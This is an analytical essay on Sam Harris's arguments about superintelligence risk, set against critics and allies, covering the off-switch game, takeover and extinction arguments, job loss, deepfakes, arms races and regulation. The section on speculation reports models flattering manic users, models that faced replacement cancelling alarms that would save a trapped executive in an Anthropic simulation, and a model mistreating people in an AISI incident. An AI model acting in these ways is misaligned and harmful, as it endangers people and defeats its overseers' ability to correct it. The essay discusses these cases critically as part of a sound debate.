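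Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out one consequence in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a machine's plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. If the machine acts at once, the plan is worth +2 on average, and if it switches itself off, the result is zero. If it lets the owner decide, the owner allows the good plan and stops the bad one, for an average of +5. So the machine does best by letting the owner decide. In symbols, where *U* is the plan's value, the average of max(*U*, 0) is at least the larger of zero and the average of *U*. The advantage disappears if the machine is already certain of *U*, and can become a disadvantage if the owner often chooses badly.

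Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could install such an objective. In *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), a Making Sense episode about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that modern AI is grown rather than crafted. Training begins with billions of random numbers. A program feeds in text, checks how each number affected the model's guess at the next word, and adjusts each one to make the right word more likely. People understand this process but not the model it produces. For example, ChatGPT flattered users who showed signs of mania, even though OpenAI had instructed it not to flatter people.

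In 2018 Yudkowsky said that an aligned AI was possible but might take two years longer to build than a careless version. By 2025 he and Soares thought that alignment research was progressing far too slowly to catch up. They also thought that if anyone built a superintelligence using anything like present methods, it no longer mattered who built it or how good their intentions were.

Flattery shows that training can miss its target, but it is weak evidence for the conclusion. People noticed the flattery and complained, and OpenAI reduced it, which is how engineers fix most things. The argument for extinction also assumes that a superintelligence would leave no time for corrections. Harris believes something close to this, since he said in the TED talk that there would seem to be only one chance to get the initial conditions right.

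He agrees with much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but apparently not with its full conclusion. He opened the same talk by saying that it was very hard to see how AI would not destroy people or lead them to destroy themselves. But when he introduced the book, he called its thesis uncompromising and presented it as theirs. Soon afterwards, in a Making Sense preview of a documentary series on AI, he compared the present generation's task to a tightrope walk, which suggests he thinks success is possible.

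### Intelligence without drives

The best-known sceptics deny that a machine would want anything. One of them is Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, later turned to neuroscience, and was Harris's guest in 2021. In his book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, builds a model of the world, while fear, hunger and ambition come from older parts of the brain. He thinks a machine that copied only the neocortex would have no desires of its own, just as a map has none.

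Harris raised this kind of objection with Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025, presenting it as a view that others hold. They replied with the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid a bus, because it can't fetch the coffee if it gets run over. Hawkins accepts that designers would have to give their machines goals. Companies have a commercial reason to do so, since they can earn more from an assistant that books a trip than from a map that does nothing. His distinction is sound, but it is reassuring only about machines that are never given tasks.

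The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes an evolutionary version of the argument. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He thinks intelligence and the will to power happen to occur together in humans because natural selection produced both. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces, he adds that a system that made paperclips and was oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power.

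Pinker is right to reject the film version of the threat, but Harris had rejected it too. A machine could gather resources to cure a disease without any drive to dominate. Calling the paperclip machine stupid also does little to answer the concern. Yudkowsky responds to arguments of this type that if a machine is dismantling the solar system, it makes no difference whether it meets someone's definition of "intelligent". Pinker makes a better point when he predicts that people who can build such a machine will also have the sense to test it and withhold power from it. Harris expects companies in a hurry to do the opposite.

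The dispute resumed in autumn 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined and repeated that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous". He also argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that each generation of models had still been better than the last at nearly everything, and that there was no good reason to expect them to stop just short of human ability.

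Pinker (2026) begins *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay of 23 November, with the grimmer ending of "AI 2027". In it, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty, spends some months building factories around people, and then kills them with biological weapons in 2030 because they are in the way. Pinker also attacks Alexander's estimates of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical reply, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

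A story like this is easy to ridicule because every detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. Such ridicule does less harm to Harris's argument because he doesn't specify a weapon or a year. Pinker could fairly answer that a claim without details is also much harder to disprove.

### The debate with Marc Andreessen

Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser and runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. According to Aktagon's summary, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he argues that the fear that AI will kill everyone comes from myths such as Prometheus and Frankenstein and rests on a category error. He sees AI as mathematics and code that isn't alive and that evolution didn't shape to fight for survival, so it doesn't want anything.

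Harris debated him three weeks later, in *Debating the Future of AI* (2023). The outline below follows a machine-made summary, Summify's *Debating the Future of AI*, so it is a guide to their positions, not their exact words. They began by agreeing that intelligence is the source of most human progress and that nobody was likely to stop developing AI.

Andreessen then repeated the charge of a category error. Harris replied that general intelligence implies autonomy and the ability to form goals that nobody foresaw. He brought up the insects that builders kill without meaning to, and added that even a machine told to make people happy might do so in a horrible way.

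Andreessen also raised what he called a thermodynamic objection. He said machines need electricity, so people could unplug a hostile one or disable it with an electromagnetic pulse. Harris answered that hospitals, banks and much else would by then depend on AI, and that shutting it off might bring them all down.

They also disagreed about whom to trust. When Harris cited worried experts, Andreessen replied that some nuclear scientists had given dreadful political advice, including support for an aggressive policy towards the Soviet Union. He preferred to look at existing technology. He said LLMs had learned from the whole record of human thought, could discuss moral questions with some sophistication, and reflected humanity. Harris pointed to their fabrications and to the chatbot that had urged a reporter to leave his wife.

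A category error means giving a thing a property that nothing of its kind could have, as when someone asks what colour the number seven is. Andreessen's charge fails because Harris's argument needs only a system that picks whichever actions lead to some result, as a chess program already does, not one with feelings or urges. Andreessen is right that evolution explains why animals try to stay alive and that software has no such history. Harris therefore needs another reason to expect self-preservation, and his is instrumental convergence. That idea fit chatbots poorly in 2023, but it fits much better now that models work for hours towards a goal.

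Harris's reply about unplugging was good but beside the point, because any system people depend on is hard to switch off, however stupid it is. Andreessen's remark about nuclear scientists is a reasonable objection to experts who recommend policies, but a weaker one to experts who say how their own systems might fail. Andreessen also hopes that LLMs are good at moral reasoning, but a model can write an excellent essay on kindness without being disposed to act kindly, a distinction Yudkowsky drew for Harris in 2018.

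### The charge of speculation

Andreessen's request to look at the actual technology was reasonable. Harris began with a machine that didn't exist, and for years his critics could say that he had no evidence. In 2025 he raised some with Yudkowsky and Soares. In a simulation by Anthropic, models that faced replacement often cancelled the alarms that would have saved a trapped executive, although the company had designed the scenario to provoke bad behaviour. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported on a test in which a leading model had seriously mistreated people outside the exercise.

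Such cases show that software can act against its makers' wishes without evolved drives, but they don't establish what goals a superintelligence would have. A model may misbehave because a scenario resembles a story in its training data, or because it carelessly applied a limit it only partly understood. Better training might fix either problem, and more capable models could behave better.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares compared ethics tests for AI to the examinations of imperial China, which selected people who could write the essays on Confucian morals that examiners wanted to read. The comparison is apt, but if misconduct counts as evidence of danger and good conduct counts for nothing, no test could ever reassure their side. They would need to say in advance what result would reassure them, such as a method reliably finding hidden goals that researchers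 had planted in a model.

METR came nearest to a direct assessment of the danger in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July. Its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. This doesn't support claims that today's systems are about to take over. But it isn't much comfort about later systems, because limited ability is the one protection that would by definition be absent with a superintelligence.

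## Why he thinks even an obedient machine is dangerous, and what he would do

Harris also argues that a superintelligence could wreck a society while doing exactly what its owners told it to. He made this case in his 2015 essay, before he turned to the control problem. He imagined that the builders get everything right, and that their machine ends drudgery and most intellectual work and can make other machines for little more than the cost of raw materials. Under present politics, he expected a few people to become unimaginably rich while the rest were "free to starve", and he thought foreign governments might go to war over the machine.

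This argument doesn't depend on a machine having the wrong goals, so someone who rejects everything Yudkowsky says about paperclips could still accept it. Harris now values it partly for that reason. In his April 2026 conversation with the technology ethicist Tristan Harris, Harris (2026) said that he remained preoccupied with the alignment problem, which he thought the largest and scariest. But it still sounds like science fiction to most people, so he found it easier to persuade them by talking about job losses and misinformation. The argument about obedient machines proves less, though, because inequality and arms races are old problems that societies have sometimes managed.

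### Whether people could still earn a living

The economic disaster requires machines that can do nearly all work, including any new kinds that appear, for less than a person needs to live on. It also requires owners and governments that won't share the proceeds.

Harris thinks AI is different from earlier machines because a truly general machine would replace all kinds of human thinking, leaving displaced workers no other jobs to move into. People who doubt that machines will leave anyone without work usually point out that after tractors replaced farmhands, the farmhands' descendants found jobs in factories and then in offices. Harris (2026) called this argument "the usual economic happy talk" in *When Robots Take Over*, an interview with the investor Vinod Khosla.

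The theory of comparative advantage provides a more careful objection. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could write five reports, while the person could write only half of one. As long as machine hours are scarce, it makes sense to leave the cooking to the person. But the theory doesn't imply that the person could earn a living. If the machine costs $2 an hour, its meals cost ten cents each, and nobody has a reason to pay the person more than 20 cents for an hour's cooking. So even if Harris is wrong that jobs would disappear, he may still be right that they wouldn't support anyone.

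His assumption about sharing is easier to attack. If AI made an economy ten times larger, a tax of one tenth would raise as much as the whole economy produces today, so voters would have good reason to demand it. When his co-host suggested in December 2025 that the government would step in quickly, Harris said that would be amazing, but that he saw nothing in history or the present to suggest people were capable of it. That is too strong, because the US Congress sent cheques to most households within weeks of the first pandemic lockdowns in 2020. However, a one-off payment from borrowed money is much easier to agree on than a permanent claim on the owners of AI.

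Tristan Harris offered a better reason for pessimism, from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay "The Intelligence Curse". Governments that get most of their revenue from oil or diamonds often neglect their people, because that revenue doesn't depend on a healthy and educated workforce. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI might do the same, and striking would give workers no leverage if nobody needed their labour. Norway avoided the resource curse, but it had a working democracy before it found oil. If the parallel holds, people should secure their share while employers still need them.

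### White-collar work and basic income

In February 2026 his co-host played him a clip of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Harris thought the forecast was as credible as anybody's. He found it ironic that AI was threatening the jobs of lawyers, doctors and software engineers before those of janitors, nurses and plumbers. He said that someone who had borrowed $200,000 for a degree might find some of the jobs in their field disappearing, and that in principle the entry-level ones were already gone.

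The period Suleyman gave runs to August 2027, and he sells the technology his forecast is about. Tristan Harris cited research by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson as evidence that the losses had begun, and described it as showing a 13% or 16% loss of entry-level work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported a narrower finding, a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That decline is worrying, but it is far short of the end of office work.

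Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, is the remedy people most often propose. Harris is more cautious about it than his predictions might suggest. He told his co-host that the research was still ambiguous, but that the trials had taken place in societies where most people still had jobs. His main complaint was that Americans can't even agree on the ethics. He said half of them think such payments should carry no stigma, and the other half think people need work to give their lives meaning.

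In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, the policy researcher Molly Kinder asks who would still police the streets, build houses or staff hospitals if everyone received enough to replace a software engineer's salary. She prefers wage insurance for older workers and a fund that makes companies pay for apprenticeships when they cut young staff. Her objection applies to the transition Harris described in February, when machines can do a lawyer's job but not a plumber's. It doesn't apply to the perfect labour-saving device of his thought experiment, which could build the houses itself. A society might therefore need Kinder's policies first and a basic income later.

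In June a listener asked whether a 26-year-old should still start medical school. Harris thought it as good a bet as any, because if doctors became obsolete, so would nearly everyone else, including chief executives, and society would have to solve the problem for all of them at once. He also expected philosophy degrees to become more practical, since people would want human judgement about which of the machines' products were worth having. This is sensible advice for someone who can't know the outcome, but few people can make a living from that kind of judgement. In April he had guessed that about 1% of employment is work people will always want a human to do, such as acting Shakespeare or playing professional basketball.

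### Vinod Khosla's happier version

Khosla, who co-founded Sun Microsystems, largely shares this forecast and welcomes it. He had told Fortune (2026) in March that AI would be able to do 80% of jobs from about 2030. On the podcast he said that half of Americans could be unemployed or underemployed by 2035 if markets were left to operate freely, and his biggest worry was that politicians would slow AI down to prevent this. He called most existing jobs servitude for survival. He imagined that 50 million new "micro-entrepreneurs" would instead bake muffins, carve wood or walk dogs for customers who prefer a human touch. AI doctors would cost about a dollar an hour, and almost all basic services except housing would be nearly free.

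Harris asked how an unemployed radiologist or truck driver was supposed to hire all these bakers and dog walkers. It is a good question, because one person's income in such an economy is another's spending, and the people with most to spend would be the owners of AI. There would also be too few micro-entrepreneurs. Half of the American labour force of about 170 million is 85 million people, and even if all 50 million micro-entrepreneurs came from that half, the other 35 million would still need something to live on.

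Cheap services would help them, since a small income goes further when medical care is almost free. But machines can't make more land where people want to live, which may be why Khosla makes an exception for housing. Harris pressed him on the wealth that would go first to investors "such as yourself". The episode's official page, also titled *When Robots Take Over*, lists a trillion-dollar plan for redistributing AI's gains as a topic. So Khosla, though the optimist in this exchange, doesn't expect the market to solve the problem alone.

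### What people would do all day

In the TED talk, Harris joked that people freed from work could play Frisbee and give each other massages. Bostrom took the question more seriously in his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which he discussed with Harris that year. Bostrom supposes that people have solved both the technical and the political problems, so nobody is poor and no machine is dangerous. In the milder case, people no longer need to work for money but still have reasons to exercise, study or raise their children. In the more extreme case, a pill keeps them fit, a device teaches them French, and a robot is a better parent than they are, so effort of any kind seems pointless.

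Bostrom suggests that things like pleasure, rich experience, and activities people value for their own sake could still make such a life good. People can also give themselves artificial purposes. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but he has chosen a goal that requires using a club.

Chess gives some support to this idea. Sam Harris told Tristan Harris that a machine will now always be the best chess player in any room, yet millions of people still play, mostly against each other. It seems much less certain that this would satisfy someone whose pride came from being needed, as a surgeon or a parent is. This is also the problem to hope for, since people would face it only after avoiding starvation and war.

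### Deepfakes and the loss of shared facts

Harris also worries about AI misinformation, which doesn't require superintelligence. One night in April 2026, after news of a ceasefire in the war in Iran, he watched a video on social media and realised he couldn't tell whether it was real. He decided to wait until a credible news organisation had checked it. He hoped that others would do the same, and that AI fakes would become so common that people would stop relying on social media for news and return to outlets such as the New York Times, provided these outlets had tools that could reliably detect fakes.

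Tristan Harris had once hoped for something similar but now doubted it. Knowing how an optical illusion works doesn't make it go away, and he had caught himself watching two or three minutes of an AI-made 1950s version of Star Wars even though he knew what it was. People also tend to remember a claim but forget where they heard it. Both points are reasons to doubt that people will simply lose interest.

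Another weakness of the remedy is that people must already trust the gatekeepers, and many Americans don't. Harris complained in December that half the country would learn about AI from Tucker Carlson and Joe Rogan. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom he interviewed in 2024 about the book *Nexus*, argues that more information doesn't by itself bring people closer to the truth. The printing press spread manuals for hunting witches as well as science. Harari wants institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes, and a ban on bots that pretend to be people. The ban seems more practical, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are true.

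Harris also sees this as part of the larger problem, because voters who can't agree on what is happening are unlikely to agree on how to divide the wealth from AI or whether to trust a treaty with China.

### Why rivals might attack

Harris asked in 2015 what Russia or China would do on hearing that a Silicon Valley company was about to build a superintelligence. He thought such a machine could wage war with unprecedented power and put its owners impossibly far ahead within months, so even a rumour of one might make people "go berserk". By December 2025 he had reversed the example, putting the chance that America would bomb China at 50-50 if China proved it had a perfectly obedient superintelligence.

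He gave no basis for this number. An attack makes sense only if a government believes that its rival's lead is decisive, that it can't catch up or steal the technology, and that war would be less bad than losing. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that the rival will dominate it, that this would do it harm *D*, and that attacking would do it harm *W*. It gains by attacking only if *p* × *D* is greater than *W*. Against a country with nuclear weapons, *W* is enormous, so *p* would have to be close to one, and a government would rarely be that sure because of a rumour.

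It is also somewhat reassuring that America alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and neither it nor the Soviet Union started a war over this. But by the same inequality, lesser attacks are more likely. Sabotaging a data centre or hacking a laboratory is far less destructive than a nuclear war, so a government might try it at a much lower *p*, and the other side might retaliate.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre disputes the idea of an AI arms race. He says AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and the real contest is over which armed forces can adopt it successfully. That figure excludes most of what worries Harris, since private companies pay for the largest models. Scharre's point about adoption matters more, because an army has to buy equipment, retrain its soldiers and change its plans before AI can help it win battles.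 That delay gives rivals time to respond and weakens the case for striking first.

### The companies and China

Harris thinks competition explains why people who once shared his fears now build the technology. He told Tristan Harris that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk had been "proper doomers" but had since dropped the aim of building AI safely for everyone's benefit in a "wanton reach for trillions of dollars". He thought Anthropic had a slightly different ethic. It had given up a Pentagon deal when it couldn't get the terms it wanted, and it had just withheld a model from the public because the model could find security flaws.

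Harris is most shocked that the builders admit the danger. In December he said that when people close to the work are asked for the chance that AI destroys humanity, they give figures such as 20%. He recalled that the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at something like one in 10,000. The AI figures are guesses, as Harris half concedes when he sets the true probabilities aside. But he is criticizing the builders' character, and someone who believes the figure and carries on is willing to take that risk whether or not the figure is right.

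Harris is much less critical of the race between countries. In *Is AI aligned with our human interests?*, an interview with Big Think, Harris (2025) said that "we need to win the arms race", because nobody should want to find out what a hostile totalitarian state would do with godlike power. He used to think autonomous weapons were bad almost by definition, but now thought that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a soldier about when to kill, and that China was certain to try to build such weapons. He added that, in the long run, the world needs enough political sanity to leave the race altogether.

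This is hard to reconcile with his argument about war. If a mere rumour of an American victory could make other countries go berserk, trying to win is dangerous even if America succeeds and the machine is perfectly obedient. Tristan Harris objected to the race for a different reason. He has argued that America won the race to build social media and harmed itself with it, and he said that AI will win a race to build something nobody can control. Sam Harris made a similar point to Khosla, who feared a powerful AI in the hands of Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping more than an AI takeover. Harris said that someone who thought there was a reasonable chance of racing towards a cliff probably wouldn't worry about China getting there first.

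Some invented scores show how it can be rational both to race and to want the race to end. A country gets 10 points if it builds a superintelligence first and controls it, −10 if its rival does, −100 if whoever builds it loses control, and 0 if both hold back. If *q* is the chance of losing control, racing against a rival who holds back is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is negative once *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. So at the 10 to 20% chance that AI leaders reportedly give, neither country should race if it can be sure the other won't.

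If the rival is racing anyway, holding back scores −10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*. Joining in, with an even chance of winning, scores −100*q*, which is always better. On these numbers the countries' main problem is trust, so they need a way to check on each other. But haste probably makes accidents more likely. If a second racer raised *q* from 10% to 20%, joining in would score −20 and holding back −19, so restraint would be slightly better even without an agreement. Harris's case for winning therefore depends on how much danger the race itself adds, which he hasn't specified.

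### Obedient to whom?

A machine that obeys its owner will also obey a bad owner. Harris pointed out in April that a system able to cure cancer could also help someone make and spread a terrible virus. In 2015 he asked whose values a superintelligence should have and whether everyone should get a vote. He imagined ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull, making the decision, and thought it obvious that no single company should decide humanity's fate.

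Bostrom calls an extreme form of this problem the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or bring both benefit and harm, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Out of billions of people, a few would do it. Bostrom thinks that protection against such an invention might require very close surveillance and much stronger global government, and he admits that building these powers would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He and Harris discussed the hypothesis in 2019.

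Suleyman describes a similar dilemma in *The Coming Wave*, which he discussed with Harris in August 2023. Too little control risks catastrophe, but enough control to rule catastrophe out could create a police state. He doubts that anyone can contain AI for good, because useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread, but he thinks people have to try.

Harris has moved between these two fears. In April he called it "insane" to treat every form of top-down control as a step towards Orwell. In June he said he had once thought it obvious that civilisation should eventually have a single world government, as he wrote in *The End of Faith*. A desirable version now seemed unthinkable for generations, he said, but he could easily imagine a totalitarian one that ruled through technology. The positions are compatible, since a safety law for AI companies is much more limited than a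 world state. But Bostrom's black ball would require something closer to a world state, and Harris no longer expects a good one.

### From a Manhattan Project to a stop button

Harris admitted in the TED talk that he had no solution. He proposed "something like a Manhattan Project" to work out how to avoid an arms race and align the machine with human interests, not to build superintelligence. Three months later Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for developing good practices, and a writer at York University asked whether this was what Harris had hoped for. It fell far short, because it was a voluntary arrangement among the companies that needed oversight and lacked the original Manhattan Project's government funding and single urgent goal.

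Nobody has built the larger project since. Tristan Harris said that safety research organisations received about $133 million in 2025, less than the AI companies spend in a day. That figure excludes the companies' own safety research, but the gap would still be very large if the total were ten times higher.

Harris seems to have changed his mind about stopping AI development. In 2016 he said there was "no brake to pull". In December 2025 he still didn't expect development to stop, but he said that "we need to be able to hit the stop button somehow". The two remarks don't strictly conflict, because the first was a prediction and the second was a wish. But if he wants a stop button, he must think that people could build one, which is more hopeful than anything in the 2016 talk.

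He wants an American president to unite the world's democracies so that they could threaten to take back their supply chains and plunge China into poverty, while offering to solve global problems jointly. He blames Donald Trump, to an extraordinary degree though not exclusively, for making such an alliance impossible. The threat might work against a government that depends on exports, but it would also give China a strong reason to become self-sufficient and to build its own superintelligence first, so the offer would have to be at least as believable as the threat.

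Sam Harris is vaguer about laws. When he suggested in April that there was basically no regulation, Tristan Harris agreed that there was very little, but both were thinking mainly of the United States government. The European Union's AI Act already placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and California had passed a safety law for the largest ones. Tristan Harris made the detailed proposals in that conversation. He wanted prison sentences for anyone who lets an AI improve itself without human involvement, product liability for AI companies, and a hotline for America and China to share evidence of AI systems escaping control.

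Harris suspected that only a disaster would bring the two countries together, and said that "a Chernobyl-scale event might be the best-case scenario". This is more optimistic than it sounds, because it assumes that AI will frighten everyone with a serious failure before it causes one they can't recover from. The remark is consistent with the "one chance" in his TED talk only if weaker systems fail first, which would give people longer to learn from mistakes than the talk implied.

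He also said in April that the problem could be solved, at least in America, if fewer than about ten people changed their minds. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, but their companies went on competing. This suggests that Harris was right about the incentives but wrong that changing a few people's minds would be enough, since each of them can sincerely want to slow down and still be afraid to go first.

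Only a rule that binds all of them would remove that fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. An American law of this kind could restrain American companies, but it would leave open the question Harris asked in April about how a country can become "slow and careful" while it is afraid of losing to China.
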